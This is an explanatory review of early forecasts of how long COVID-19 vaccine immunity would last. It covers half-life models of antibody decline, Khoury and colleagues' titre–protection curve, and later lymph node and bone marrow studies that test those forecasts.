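Pegu and colleagues' results also directly test the forecast dates for the variants. Average neutralisation of Beta was forecast to drop below the limit on day 100. On day 209, 54% of the blood samples still neutralised Beta in the pseudovirus test and 58% did in the live-virus test. For Gamma, the forecast date was day 202, and 85% of the samples still neutralised it on day 209 in the pseudovirus test.

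Most of the error probably comes from mixing two versions of the spike. Luo, Hu and Letterio took their variant adjustments from comparisons with D614G, a mutated form of the virus that dominated for most of 2020. They applied these adjustments to titres that Doria-Rose and colleagues had measured against the original spike, which lacks that mutation. Pegu and colleagues found that in this pseudovirus test, titres against D614G were three times as high. The forecast therefore started the variant curves about three times too low.

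This error is easy to correct if decline is exponential, because each halving of the titre brings the crossing date forward by one half-life. The forecast's gap of 227 days between the original strain and Beta is 3.3 half-lives, or a tenfold loss of neutralisation. A threefold error shifts the date by 1.6 half-lives, or about 109 days. Adding those days moves Beta's crossing date from day 100 to day 209, when about half of the samples should have been above the limit, as they were. A match this close is partly luck, but it suggests that the method was sounder than its published dates imply.

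By the same arithmetic, immune escape could reduce protection much more than waning. If antibodies neutralise a new variant ten times less well, the immediate loss equals seven and a half months of waning. The forecast of more than a year of protection applied to the original virus, which variants were already replacing. Luo, Hu and Letterio modelled four variants, but not Delta, which soon became dominant.

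### The same trial at eleven months

Nobody could follow these volunteers' two-dose curves much beyond the first year, because 31 of the 35 people originally in the 100 µg group had received a third dose in follow-up studies by the end of April 2021, before the forecast appeared. But Anderson and colleagues took blood just before the third dose, which gives one later point to test the curves against.

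The most useful samples come from 48 people who were a median of 10.6 months past their second dose, at about day 353. Their average pseudovirus titres against D614G were 127 and 110 in the two groups that the study compared, an 11- to 13-fold fall from the peak of 1,399 measured with the same test in the 100 µg group. That is between the falls implied by the two curves from day 43 to day 353, which are about 8-fold for the power law and 23-fold for the exponential. In the live-virus test, the titre had fallen about 8-fold from its peak, much closer to the power law's 6-fold than to the exponential's 24-fold.

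These comparisons are rough because only 28 of the 48 had received 100 µg in their first two doses, while eight had received 50 µg and 12 had received 250 µg. Even so, neutralising antibody had clearly declined more slowly than it would have with a constant half-life of 69 days. The curve that fitted better up to day 209 predicted day 353 less accurately. All the volunteers who had received two doses of 100 or 250 µg still had detectable neutralisation of D614G pseudovirus.

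The decline should slow like this as long-lived plasma cells supply a growing share of the remaining antibody. *Six-month longitudinal immune kinetics after mRNA-1273 vaccination*, a study of young adults given Moderna's vaccine, also found a rapid decline followed by a slower one.

### Half-lives in other groups

Later studies, some much larger, produced different half-life estimates. Bayart, Douxfils and colleagues (2021), in *Waning of IgG, Total and Neutralizing Antibodies 6 Months Post-Vaccination with BNT162b2*, followed 231 Belgian health workers after the Pfizer vaccine. In those with no earlier infection, they estimated a half-life of 114 days for all spike-binding antibodies together, 21 days for IgG (the most common type in blood) and 16 days for neutralising antibodies, which they measured in a subgroup. At six months every participant still had binding antibody, but 55% of the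 previously uninfected people in the subgroup had no detectable neutralising antibody.

Part of the difference from the Moderna volunteers comes from the starting point. Bayart and colleagues took their first sample after the second dose only a week later, close to the peak, so their measurements included the steepest part of the fall. Average neutralising titres dropped 15-fold in the next two months and fivefold in the three months after that, with half-lives of about 16 and 39 days respectively. Doria-Rose and colleagues began their fit two weeks after the second dose. They also used a different test and studied a vaccine with more than three times as much mRNA.

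Bayart and colleagues also predicted that antibody would fall below their tests' cut-offs after 229 days for IgG and 830 days for total antibody, but cautioned that the link to protection was still unclear. *Robust SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Responses in Asian COVID-Naïve Subjects* projected that neutralising antibody would stay detectable until about day 241 after the second Pfizer dose and, less cautiously, said this suggested prolonged immunity.

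*SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Dynamics in Healthcare Workers after mRNA Vaccination* included 247 people who stayed free of infection. Neutralising antibody at nine months was 20% of its two-month level after the Pfizer vaccine and 69% after Moderna's. A half-life of 69 days would have left about 12%. The Moderna figure may overstate how well the antibody lasted. The middle half of Moderna recipients had readings between 3.3 and 3.65 at two months, a range so narrow that levels may have been near the highest the test could measure, hiding much of the early decline.

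At the slow end of the estimates, *mRNA vaccine-induced SARS-CoV-2 spike-specific IFN-γ and IL-2 T-cell responses*, a study of care-home staff, reported a half-life of 408 days for live-virus neutralisation, with a range of 91 to 1,063, based on only two sampling times. Half-lives also vary widely between individuals. In *The Impact of Vaccination Frequency on COVID-19 Public Health Outcomes*, Yuan, Stoddard and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier estimate that 95% of neutralising half-lives after Moderna vaccination lie between 33 and 320 days. A forecast date calculated for the average person would be months wrong for many others.

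A forecast can allow for a decline that slows over time by using two half-lives. *Estimating long-term vaccine effectiveness against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a model with an early half-life of 35 days and a later one of 581 days (interval 354 to 872). These half-lives apply to an overall level of immunity that the modellers inferred from vaccine effectiveness, not to measured antibodies. Estimating them also depended on long follow-up, which no forecaster had in early 2021.

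Estimates of how long antibodies last still depend on the choice of curve. Kumar, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Immunological imprinting shapes the cross-reactive antibody responses*, fitted the same two formulas to six months of data from ten people who had received a vaccine updated for KP.2, a descendant of Omicron. The half-life of neutralising antibody against KP.2 was 114 days with the exponential and 390 days with the power law. Against the original strain, the corresponding half-lives were 217 and 1,359 days.

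The threshold was easier to improve. In *Determining the Time of Booster Dose Based on the Half-Life*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced the detection limit with a titre of 24, which they matched to 78% efficacy against symptomatic disease in the large Moderna trial. They studied 26 recipients of Moderna's vaccine and 25 of Pfizer's. In the nine people from each group who gave repeated samples, neutralising half-lives were 90 to 110 days for Moderna and 68 to 81 for Pfizer, depending on the variant. Average titres against D614G would fall to 24 about 325 days after the second dose for Moderna and 253 days for Pfizer, and those against Delta after 274 and 226 days. These dates refer to a stated level of protection, but they still assume a constant half-life and depend on a conversion between two laboratories' tests.

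## Predicting protection from neutralising antibody levels

In May 2021, David Khoury, Miles Davenport and colleagues in Australia published a curve linking neutralising titre to efficacy. Luo, Hu and Letterio's forecast from the same month had lacked such a curve. The curve expressed a correlate of protection as an equation, and Khoury's group used it to make the most explicit of the early forecasts.

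### Seven vaccines on one scale

Since the first trials had too few cases among vaccinated people to reveal a correlate, Khoury and colleagues compared vaccines with one another instead. Seven vaccines had results from large trials: Moderna's, Pfizer's, AstraZeneca's, Johnson & Johnson's, Novavax's, Russia's Sputnik V and China's CoronaVac. Their efficacies against symptomatic disease ranged from about 50% to 95%, and a small early trial of each had measured antibody levels. If neutralising antibody mattered, the vaccines that produced more of it should have protected more people.

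The early trials used different laboratory tests, so their titres were not directly comparable. But each trial also tested blood from recovered COVID-19 patients, so Khoury and colleagues divided each vaccine's average titre by the recovered patients' average. On this scale Moderna's vaccine scored 4.1, Pfizer's 2.4 and AstraZeneca's 0.54. The team added an eighth data point from a study of reinfection among recovered people, whose average is 1 by definition.

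Johns Hopkins' review of the work, *Neutralizing antibody levels are highly predictive of immune protection from symptomatic SARS-CoV-2*, reports a rank correlation of 0.905 between titre and efficacy, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The reviewers thought it sensible to put the trials on a common scale by comparing vaccinated people's antibody levels with those of recovered patients, but warned that the trials had chosen these patients differently. If one trial's recovered patients had twice the antibody of another's because they had been sicker, its vaccine would look half as strong. The trials also defined symptomatic and severe disease differently.

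### The curve

Khoury and colleagues described one person's protection with a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

protection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₅₀)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the person's titre on the recovered-patient scale, x₅₀ is the value of x at which protection reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. In the best fit, protection against symptomatic disease reached 50% at a titre 20.2% of the recovered-patient average (interval 14.4% to 28.4%). *Platform for isolation and characterization of SARS-CoV-2 variants enables rapid characterization*, a later paper that uses the model, gives k as 3.1.

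With these values, a person whose titre equals the recovered average has about 90% protection. Someone with a fifth of that titre has 50%, and someone with a twenty-fifth has 10%. Because protection rises gradually with titre, no single titre separates the protected from the unprotected. The team also tried an all-or-nothing version, in which everyone above a cut-off is fully protected. The estimated cut-off was 28.6% of the recovered average, not far from the 20% that gives 50% protection on the smooth curve.

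Vaccinated people differ widely in titre, so a vaccine's efficacy is the average of the curve over all of them:

efficacy = ∫ N(x; μ, σ) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₅₀))) dx

N is a normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the vaccine's average titre and σ is the spread between people. The fitted σ of 0.46 means about two-thirds of people are within a factor of 2.9 of the average. The spread lowers efficacy when the average is high. A person with Moderna's average titre has 98% protection on this curve, but the vaccinated group as a whole has 96%, because some people responded poorly.

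The team fitted a second curve for severe disease, with nearly the same shape but shifted to lower titres. It reaches 50% protection at about 3% of the average titre in people who had recovered from COVID-19.

### A forecast to day 250

To turn the curve into a forecast, the group let the average titre fall with a constant half-life, h. Its logarithm then declines in a straight line:

μ after t days = μ at the start − log₁₀(2) × t ÷ h

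*Predicting vaccine effectiveness against severe COVID-19 over time and against variants* (Cromer, Steain and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, gives the titre's half-life as 108 days. Over 250 days the titre halves 2.3 times, leaving a fifth of the starting level.

The table applies the equations to a strong vaccine (Moderna's) and a weaker one (AstraZeneca's, with doses four weeks apart). Its values are calculated from parameters in later papers, not copied from the 2021 results. The starting titres and σ come from the appendix to *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging among Persons with SARS-CoV-2*. For severe disease, the 50% point of 3.1% comes from Cromer and colleagues, and the k of 3.08 comes from *Predicting COVID-19 booster immunogenicity against future SARS-CoV-2 variants*.

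| | Start | Day 250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderna** | | |
| Average titre (recovered patients = 1) | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| Efficacy against symptomatic disease | 96% | 80% |
| Efficacy against severe disease | 99.6% | 97% |
| **AstraZeneca** | | |
| Average titre (recovered patients = 1) | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Efficacy against symptomatic disease | 73% | 35% |
| Efficacy against severe disease | 95% | 78% |

Both titres fall fivefold, but AstraZeneca's vaccine loses 37 percentage points of efficacy against symptomatic disease and Moderna's only 16. Most Moderna recipients start on the flat top of the curve, where the first halving of titre lowers the group's efficacy by about 4 points, compared with about 15 for AstraZeneca recipients, who start on the slope. The efficacy of a vaccine with a high starting titre can therefore seem stable for months while antibody levels fall quickly, which is another reason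 why two months of trial data showed so little about waning.

The published forecast had the same pattern. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2021), at the University of Washington, summarised it in a note with the same title as the paper: neutralising titres might decline significantly over the first 250 days, while protection against severe disease might largely remain. The University of Sydney's *Scientists find new way of predicting COVID-19 vaccine efficacy* (2021) reports that the researchers predicted immunity would wane significantly within a year. Khoury said the findings "suggest we may be looking at annual vaccine boosters".

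The curve was fitted to symptomatic disease, so it does not directly forecast protection against infection without symptoms, though these summaries often describe a loss of protection against "infection".

### From differences between vaccines to changes over time

The curve came from comparing different vaccines soon after the last dose, and the forecast applied it to a single vaccine over time. This is sound if the antibodies present at a given time protect people, or if whatever provides the protection declines at the same rate as the antibodies.

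But a high early titre might instead reflect a stronger immune response overall. Vaccines that produce more antibody may also produce more memory B cells and T cells, which could explain part of the difference in efficacy. If these cells outlast the antibody, protection will fall more slowly than the curve implies. The University of Sydney acknowledged in its announcement that the study used early responses to project later immunity, and called for future studies to confirm the predictions.

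According to the announcement, the analysis had also correctly predicted the efficacy of a new vaccine. This was a useful test of the curve, but it again compared different vaccines and did not show how protection changes over time.

A smaller problem is that the curve pairs a titre measured near its peak with cases counted over the following months, when titres were already falling. The 50% point is therefore somewhat higher than the titre people had when they were exposed to the virus. With a half-life of 108 days and two months of follow-up, the average titre during the trial would be about 17% below its starting level, so the error is modest. Cromer and colleagues later corrected for it.

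A more direct test is to follow the same people and see whether their risk depends on their current titre or on their titre after vaccination. *Neutralizing antibody immune correlates in COVAIL trial recipients* did this in a trial of second booster doses by estimating each participant's titre on every day of follow-up. The daily estimate was more strongly related to the risk of COVID-19 than the titre measured 15 days after the booster. This supports the assumption behind the forecast, although the participants had already had several vaccine doses and the researchers wanted longer follow-up.

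Cromer and colleagues tested the forecast against observed protection. They collected 157 estimates of effectiveness against symptomatic disease for different vaccines, variants and times since vaccination. The original studies had no matching antibody measurements, so the team calculated the titre expected in each group, treating a new variant as an immediate drop in titre. The rank correlation between calculated titre and observed effectiveness was 0.95.

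That result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about waning than it first appears, because the 157 estimates differ by vaccine and variant as well as by time, and a model that handled only the first two well could still score highly. A rank correlation also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so it can be high even if every prediction is too high or too low. *Immune correlates analysis of a phase 3 trial of the AZD1222* notes that the model somewhat underestimated the effectiveness of AZD1222, the AstraZeneca vaccine, so the steep loss in the table above may be too pessimistic. Part of the gap could come from the observational studies, since Cromer and colleagues had earlier found that a common design for such studies tends to give higher figures than randomised trials.

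The 25-point fall in the four-vaccine analysis that Hatzakis and colleagues cite makes a loss of the predicted size at least plausible, although the spread of new variants may have contributed to that fall.

### Does neutralising antibody cause the protection?

Johns Hopkins' reviewers of the 2021 study pointed out that a correlate can predict protection without causing it. This matters for a forecast because a marker that only correlates with protection in the first weeks may stop predicting it later.

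The best evidence that neutralising antibodies cause protection comes from people who receive antibodies by injection instead of a vaccine, because they have no vaccine-induced T cells or memory B cells. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* estimated daily titres for participants in Moderna's large vaccine trial and in a trial of two injected antibodies, and related those titres to the risk of COVID-19 in each trial.

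Elias, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralising antibodies and protection from progression to severe COVID-19*, cite evidence that antibodies given in advance to people with no earlier immunity prevent COVID-19 at levels similar to those that protect vaccinated people. Neutralising antibodies alone can therefore provide this protection, so predicting protection against symptomatic disease from titres is much better supported than it was in May 2021. This evidence does not rule out a contribution from T cells, and Elias and colleagues still think that other immune responses may help protect against severe disease.

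### Comparing people who had the same vaccine

Patterns in group averages don't always hold among individuals. By late 2021, two trials had recorded enough cases to compare people who had received the same vaccine.

Researchers on the Oxford-AstraZeneca trial in Britain measured antibodies 28 days after the second dose and compared 171 vaccinated people who later tested positive with 1,404 who did not. Higher levels on all four antibody tests were associated with a lower risk of symptomatic disease. Risk again fell gradually as levels rose, and no level guaranteed protection.

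The participants also took a swab at home every week, so the trial detected infections without symptoms. None of the four tests predicted these infections. They made up only 97 of the 171 cases, so the trial could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the finding did not support using the curve to predict infection in general, which governments needed to forecast if they hoped to stop transmission.

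The Moderna study compared 36 vaccinated people who fell ill with 1,005 who did not, and also found lower risk at higher titres. But the published thresholds seemed to conflict. Khoury and colleagues' threshold for 50% protection is equivalent to about 54 international units per millilitre, a scale based on a World Health Organization reference sample. Although 70% protection should require more antibody, the two trials linked it to only 4 and 8 units when measured with a pseudovirus test.

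### The 2023 reconciliation

In 2023, Khoury's group and two of the researchers behind the Moderna study addressed the conflict. *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging among Persons with SARS-CoV-2* attributes much of it to differences between laboratory tests. International units were meant to make titres comparable, but six sets of measurements after Moderna's vaccine still gave averages from 247 to 1,404 units. In the Oxford-AstraZeneca trial, the titre for 70% protection was more than four times as high when measured with live virus as with pseudovirus.

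The team therefore assumed that people given a particular vaccine have the same average titre in every study, and rescaled each study's results so that these averages matched.

On the 2021 curve, 70% protection requires about 100 units, roughly 12 times the 8 units estimated from the Oxford-AstraZeneca trial. On the recovered-patient scale, the gap is only about twofold. The trial's average titre was about 23 units, so 8 units is 35% of the vaccine's average. That average is 0.54 on the recovered-patient scale, so 8 units corresponds to 0.19, half the 0.38 that the 2021 curve requires.

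For Moderna, the same calculation reduces the gap from 25-fold to sixfold. The gap remains large because only about a tenth of the participants in the Moderna study had titres below the average for recovered patients, so its curve was largely guesswork at the low levels where 70% protection would lie. The curves agreed well where each study had plenty of participants. Results from a third study, of Israeli health workers given Pfizer's vaccine, also fitted.

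Some of this agreement was unavoidable. Each trial's curve, averaged over its participants, has to roughly reproduce the efficacy seen in that trial, and Khoury and colleagues had fitted their curve to the efficacies of the same vaccines. Once the average titres match, the curves must pass close to each other near the middle of the data. Their similar slopes are more informative, because the slope determines how much protection should be lost for a given fall in titre. The agreement supports using the curve for moderate falls in titre, but not for very large ones.

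It also shows that the curve can't reliably forecast one person's protection from a blood test, because antibody measurements vary too much. When the laboratory ran the same sample 29 times, the logarithms of the results had a standard deviation of 0.41. Even if a laboratory averages two measurements, a person whose true protection is 50% could receive an estimate anywhere from 15% to 85%.

### A borrowed half-life

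The curve needs a future titre as its input, and in May 2021 nobody had followed large numbers of vaccinated people for 250 days, so Khoury and colleagues used the rate of decline in people who had recovered from infection. To justify this, they compared the two groups from 26 to 115 days after vaccination or the start of symptoms, the period for which they had data on both. The half-lives were 65 days in vaccinated people and 58 in recovered patients, a difference that chance could easily explain. Applying the longer half-life of 108 days to vaccinated people assumes that their decline would later slow down, as it did in recovered patients.

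If neutralising titres had halved every 108 days in the Moderna volunteers whom Doria-Rose and colleagues studied, they would have fallen 2.9-fold between days 43 and 209. They actually fell about fivefold. By day 353 the expected fall was 7.3-fold, while Anderson and colleagues' measurements imply a fall of 8- to 13-fold. The borrowed half-life was clearly too long for the first six months, but less wrong by the end of the first year.

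*Prediction of long-term kinetics of vaccine-elicited neutralizing antibody* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by putting measured titres into the same model. Titres fell about sixfold for Moderna and nearly fivefold for Pfizer between one month and six to eight months after the second dose. The model estimated that the two vaccines' average efficacy against infection with the original virus fell from 91.7% to 67.4% over the same period.

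The next table repeats the day-250 calculation for symptomatic disease with other rates of decline. The first and third rows use the ends of Cromer and colleagues' interval for the half-life. The last row uses the two-stage decline in *The changing health impact of vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later study that adapted Khoury and colleagues' approach.

| Assumed half-life | Fall in titre by day 250 | Moderna efficacy | AstraZeneca efficacy |
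|---|---|---|---|
| 159 days | 3-fold | 88% | 48% |
| 108 days | 5-fold | 80% | 35% |
| 82 days | 8-fold | 71% | 25% |
| 65 days | 14-fold | 59% | 16% |
| 50 days for six months, then 250 days | 15-fold | 57% | 15% |

Every row supports the forecast that protection would fall markedly within 250 days. But the same curve gives both 88% and 57% for the same vaccine, and a government deciding when to offer boosters would have interpreted those figures very differently. The 2025 study *Health impact and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 booster vaccination strategies* nevertheless still used the group's model, with a fixed rate of exponential decline over the first 250 days.

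### Sixty severe cases

The forecast for severe disease was based on much less evidence. Cromer and colleagues report that it relied on five trials with only 60 severe cases in total. No trial had found an efficacy against severe disease below 85%, so the lower part of the curve, where protection fades, was an extrapolation.

The interval for the 50% point ran from 0.7% to 15% of the recovered average, a 20-fold range. Moving the 50% point across that range, with everything else unchanged, puts AstraZeneca's efficacy against severe disease at day 250 between 42% and 95%, while Moderna's stays at 85% or above. In May 2021, the claim that protection against severe disease would largely last was therefore fairly secure for a vaccine with a high starting titre, but closer to a guess for one with a lower titre. When the group later compared predictions with observed effectiveness, the rank correlation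 for severe disease was 0.72, which is substantial but lower than for symptomatic disease.

The severe-disease curve also helps explain how people with no detectable neutralising antibody could still be protected. The antibody level that halves the risk of severe disease was below the detection limit of five of the seven laboratory tests used in the early trials, so someone could have that level and still get a negative result. Cromer and colleagues point out that many such people have antibodies that more sensitive tests can measure.

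### Another model, another answer

In September 2021, Cohen, Stuart and colleagues published *Quantifying the role of naturally- and vaccine-derived neutralizing antibodies*, which used trial data and an S-shaped relationship between titre and protection similar to those used by Khoury and colleagues. They forecast that two doses of Pfizer's vaccine would give more than 80% protection against infection with the Delta variant for over a year. Chen and colleagues estimated 38.5% protection for the same vaccine, variant and outcome after only six to eight months.

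Some of the difference came from the titres. Cohen and colleagues assumed that antibody levels fall at the same rate after vaccination as after infection, and took that rate from patients and health workers followed for eleven months. Chen and colleagues used titres measured in vaccinated people, which had dropped faster. The curves relating titre to protection also differed. Cohen and colleagues put 50% protection against symptomatic disease at a tenth of the average titre in recovered people, half the level in the 2021 study, and fitted separate curves for immunity from vaccination and from infection.

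Cohen and colleagues assumed that some protection against severe disease remains after antibody runs out, whereas on Khoury and colleagues' curve protection eventually falls to zero with the titre. In Cohen and colleagues' model, people with a history of immunity who become infected keep about a 20% lower risk of developing symptoms, and those who develop symptoms keep a similar reduction in the risk of severe disease. This remaining protection represents immune memory, which a neutralisation test does not measure. Forecasting protection years ahead requires knowing how much antibody will remain under either model, but Cohen and colleagues' model also requires knowing how long the memory cells will last.

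## Predicting years of protection from immune cells in lymph nodes

Antibody measurements alone cannot show how long immune memory will last. On 28 June 2021, Jackson Turner, Ali Ellebedy and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis published a study of an earlier stage of the immune response, when memory B cells and plasma cells form in the lymph nodes. They found that the Pfizer vaccine had started an unusually long reaction there. That day, news outlets reported that mRNA vaccines might protect people for years and that most recipients might not need boosters.

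### Sampling the lymph nodes

The reaction takes place in germinal centres, temporary structures that form inside lymph nodes after infection or vaccination. B cells that recognise the target multiply there, and their antibody genes mutate as they do. Cells whose antibodies bind the target better are more likely to survive and multiply again, so the antibodies improve over several weeks. Some surviving cells leave as memory B cells and others as plasma cells. Immunologists think most long-lived plasma cells form this way.

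The team took blood from 41 healthy adults given the Pfizer vaccine, eight of whom had already had COVID-19. They also sampled the lymph nodes of 14 volunteers aged 28 to 52 with no earlier infection. A vaccine injected into the upper arm drains to nodes in the armpit, so a clinician used ultrasound to guide a fine needle into one of these nodes and drew out cells. The team then counted the germinal centre B cells that attached to fluorescently labelled spike protein. They did this 3, 4, 5, 7 and 15 weeks after the first dose.

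All 14 volunteers had spike-binding germinal centre B cells after the first dose. Ten gave samples 12 weeks after their second dose (week 15), and in eight of them these cells were still at or near their peak. That was a strong response by the standards of the time. In mice given a conventional vaccine, germinal centres usually peak within two weeks and shrink at least tenfold over the next month or so. In people given a seasonal flu vaccine, researchers had found influenza-specific germinal centre cells in only three of eight.

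The sample was so small that eight out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%, and it included nobody over 52. The blood results were also less hopeful than the lymph node results, since the volunteers' antibody levels peaked about two weeks after the second dose and had fallen by week 15.

### How the finding became a forecast of years

Turner, Ellebedy and colleagues called persistent germinal centres a good sign for long-lived plasma cells, but said future studies would have to check whether such cells appeared in the bone marrow. The university's press release, *COVID-19 vaccine generates immune structures critical for lasting immunity* (Bhandari, 2021), was a little bolder. It described the response as "potentially long-lasting", but gave no number of years and attached no condition about how the virus might change.

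The same day, a New York Times article, also published as The Irish Times' *Pfizer and Moderna vaccines may produce lasting immunity, study finds*, reported that the immune reaction might protect people "for years". It said most vaccinated people might not need boosters, provided that "the virus and its variants do not evolve much beyond their current forms", which was "not guaranteed".

Scientists had to infer that protection might last for years, because the study had followed its volunteers for only 15 weeks and the companies' trials had so far shown at least six months of protection. In Live Science's *Pfizer and Moderna vaccines may provide years of protection from COVID-19*, Ellebedy explained that a reaction lasting months had probably produced many memory cells that would live for years. Some cells would probably also settle in the bone marrow and make antibody for life. But he said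 his team did not yet know whether cells would settle there, and that people might still need boosters.

Some outlets featured the condition about the virus prominently. Live Science put it in the subheading, and KFF Health News' *MRNA Vaccines May Protect For Years* added "With One Big Caveat" to its headline. But The Week's *Study suggests Pfizer, Moderna COVID-19 vaccines could provide 'years' of protection* reduced it to a phrase about existing variants, and AllSides' *Pfizer And Moderna Vaccines May Offer Years-Long Protection Against Covid-19, Scientists Say* (2021) reported without any condition that vaccinated people might not need a booster "for years". Peter English, a retired consultant in communicable disease control, also omitted the condition when he told the Science Media Centre that the immunity was likely to be long-term and to remain effective against variants.

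The reported number of people with the response changed too. The Irish Times reported that germinal centres were highly active at week 15 in all 14 participants, although only ten had given samples then and eight of them had shown the sustained response. Two weeks later, NIH's *mRNA Vaccines May Pack More Persistent Punch Against COVID-19 Than Thought* reported active germinal centres at week 15 in all the participants sampled. NIH kept the condition about variants, while suggesting that people might not need a booster "for quite some time".

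The condition dealt only with immune escape, so readers who saw it still got a strong forecast about waning. Deepta Bhattacharya, an immunologist at the University of Arizona, put that forecast most plainly when he told the New York Times that any need for a booster would be "variant-based, not based on waning of immunity", and that he didn't see that happening. The condition was also already in doubt, because the volunteers' blood in the study neutralised a virus with the Beta variant's spike about four times less well than an earlier strain.

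Most of the coverage also left out whether the lasting protection would be against infection or only against severe disease.

### The steps from lymph node to protection

Several steps lie between an active germinal centre and years of antibody protection, and in June 2021 the evidence was much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence in June 2021 |
|---|---|
| The vaccine produces germinal centres that last for months | Direct, from eight of ten people at week 15 |
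| These produce memory B cells and plasma cells | Partly direct: all 14 people had spike-specific antibody-secreting cells in their lymph nodes |
| Some plasma cells settle in the bone marrow and become long-lived | None after vaccination, some after infection |
| Long-lived plasma cells keep antibody steady for years | Good evidence from other vaccines, such as tetanus |
| The steady level is high enough to protect | None |
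| The virus stays much the same | Variants were already spreading |

A forecaster who was 80% sure of each of the last four steps and treated them as independent should have been 41% sure that all four would hold.

The best support for the third step came from the same team's earlier work on infection. *SARS-CoV-2 infection induces long-lived bone marrow plasma cells in humans* reported spike-specific plasma cells in the bone marrow of 14 of 18 people who had recovered from COVID-19, and in none of 11 people who had not had it. The team took the marrow seven to eight months after infection, by which time most short-lived cells should have died. But bone marrow also contains recently arrived plasma cells, many of which die before they mature, so finding a cell there does not show that it will live for years.

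Memory B cells could not fill this gap. Lewis and colleagues describe a study of 40 volunteers that found no significant association between memory B cell and antibody levels for most of the viruses and vaccines tested. They conclude that the body regulates the two separately. A person can therefore keep plenty of memory B cells while their antibody level falls, and a forecast based on the memory cells would miss the fall.

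### Looking in the bone marrow

The missing test took three years to appear. *SARS-CoV-2 Plasma Cells are Not Durably Established in the Bone Marrow* (Nguyen, Hentenaar and colleagues, 2024) examined marrow taken from 19 healthy adults aged 20 to 65, between 2.5 and 33 months after their first dose of an mRNA vaccine. The volunteers had received two to five doses, and five reported having had COVID-19. All had been vaccinated against influenza and tetanus, so the three vaccines could be compared within the same people.

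The researchers sorted antibody-secreting cells from the bone marrow into three groups by their surface proteins. Long-lived plasma cells carry the protein CD138 and have lost another, CD19. The newest arrivals carry CD19 but not CD138, and an intermediate group carries both. After keeping the cells overnight in conditions that imitate the marrow, the researchers counted how many released IgG against each target. The percentages below are average shares of all IgG-secreting cells in each group.

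| Cells in the bone marrow | Influenza | Tetanus | SARS-CoV-2 spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest arrivals (8 people) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Intermediate (15 people) | 3.4% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Long-lived (17 people) | 7.3% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| People with any such long-lived cells | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 6 of 17 |

Spike-specific cells had clearly reached the marrow after vaccination. In the intermediate group, they were about as common as influenza-specific cells and several times as common as tetanus-specific ones. But very few spike-specific cells were in the long-lived group, where influenza- and tetanus-specific cells were most common.

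Antibody levels in the blood were consistent with this. Differences in the number of long-lived tetanus-specific cells accounted for 83% of the variation in people's tetanus antibody levels. Long-lived spike-specific cells accounted for 2% of the variation in spike antibody levels, while the two shorter-lived groups accounted for 52%. Among eight people who gave repeated blood samples, spike antibody levels declined within three to six months of vaccination unless they had a booster, whereas influenza and tetanus antibody levels stayed fairly stable.

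The marrow results make it more likely that the intermediate cells, rather than long-lived plasma cells, had slowed the decline in the Moderna volunteers' antibodies by month 11. New intermediate cells may still have been arriving from germinal centres. Such cells could slow the decline for a year or so, but they give much less reason than long-lived ones would to extend the flatter part of the curve over many years.

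*Deficient Generation of Spike-Specific Long-Lived Plasma Cells in the Bone Marrow* (Tehrani, Habibzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found much the same after infection. The researchers sampled 20 unvaccinated people a median of 184 days after they caught COVID-19 in 2020. Long-lived plasma cells specific to the spike were significantly rarer than those specific to tetanus, and the researchers found none in people who had been severely ill. The shortage therefore doesn't seem to be limited to mRNA vaccines.

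### How secure is the negative result?

The comparison with tetanus and influenza is slightly unfair because the volunteers were first exposed to both in childhood, and decades of further vaccinations or infections gave them time to build up long-lived cells. Their first exposure to the spike protein was less than three years earlier. Nguyen and colleagues found no link between the time since the first dose and the number of long-lived spike-specific cells. This is evidence against a slow build-up, but 17 people are too few to rule one out.

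Two volunteers gave bone marrow more than once. In the first, none of the long-lived cells were spike-specific at 2.5 or 14 months, and 0.31% were at 23 months. In the second, 0.40% were spike-specific at 28 months and 0.33% at 33 months, about a tenth of the share specific to tetanus. If long-lived spike-specific cells do accumulate, they do so far too slowly to have supported the forecast made in 2021.

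A German group had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023. The Berlin institute DRFZ announced in *Immunschutz durch langlebige Plasmazellen nach mRNA-Impfung* that Axel Schulz and colleagues had found spike-specific plasma cells without the surface protein CD19 in the marrow of vaccinated people, and that mRNA vaccination could "confer long-lasting immune protection". Nguyen and colleagues replied that those cells still carried another surface protein, CD45, which most long-lived plasma cells carry at much lower levels. In the German data too, none of the cells lacking both proteins were specific to the spike.

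In *The microbiome–metabolite–vaccine axis*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider the marrow studies compatible, since finding spike-specific cells in marrow does not show how long they will live. That seems right. The groups agree that vaccination sends plasma cells to the marrow but disagree about which surface proteins mark a cell that will live for decades. Nobody has followed individual human cells long enough to settle this, but the rapid fall in spike antibody fits better with the more pessimistic view that the cells will not last that long.

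Why the cells fail to mature is unclear. Cohen (2024), in *Missing immune cells may explain why COVID-19 vaccine protection quickly wanes*, reports one explanation, that the virus's spikes are too far apart. The receptor on a B cell has two arms, and binding two viral proteins at once sends the cell a stronger signal to become a long-lived plasma cell. Spikes on SARS-CoV-2 are about 25 nanometres apart, too far for one receptor to reach two easily. Many viruses that trigger lasting antibody production have rigid surface proteins only 5 to 10 nanometres apart.

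Pamela Bjorkman, a structural biologist at Caltech, doubts that spacing matters so much, because influenza's surface proteins are close together and people still lack durable immunity to it. But influenza changes constantly, so people can catch it again without having lost their old antibodies. Nguyen and colleagues cite elderly people who still had neutralising antibody to the 1918 influenza virus almost 90 years later. This weakens influenza as evidence against the spacing explanation. It also shows a limit of the 2021 forecast, because even a full stock of long-lived plasma cells would not have guaranteed protection against a virus that kept changing.

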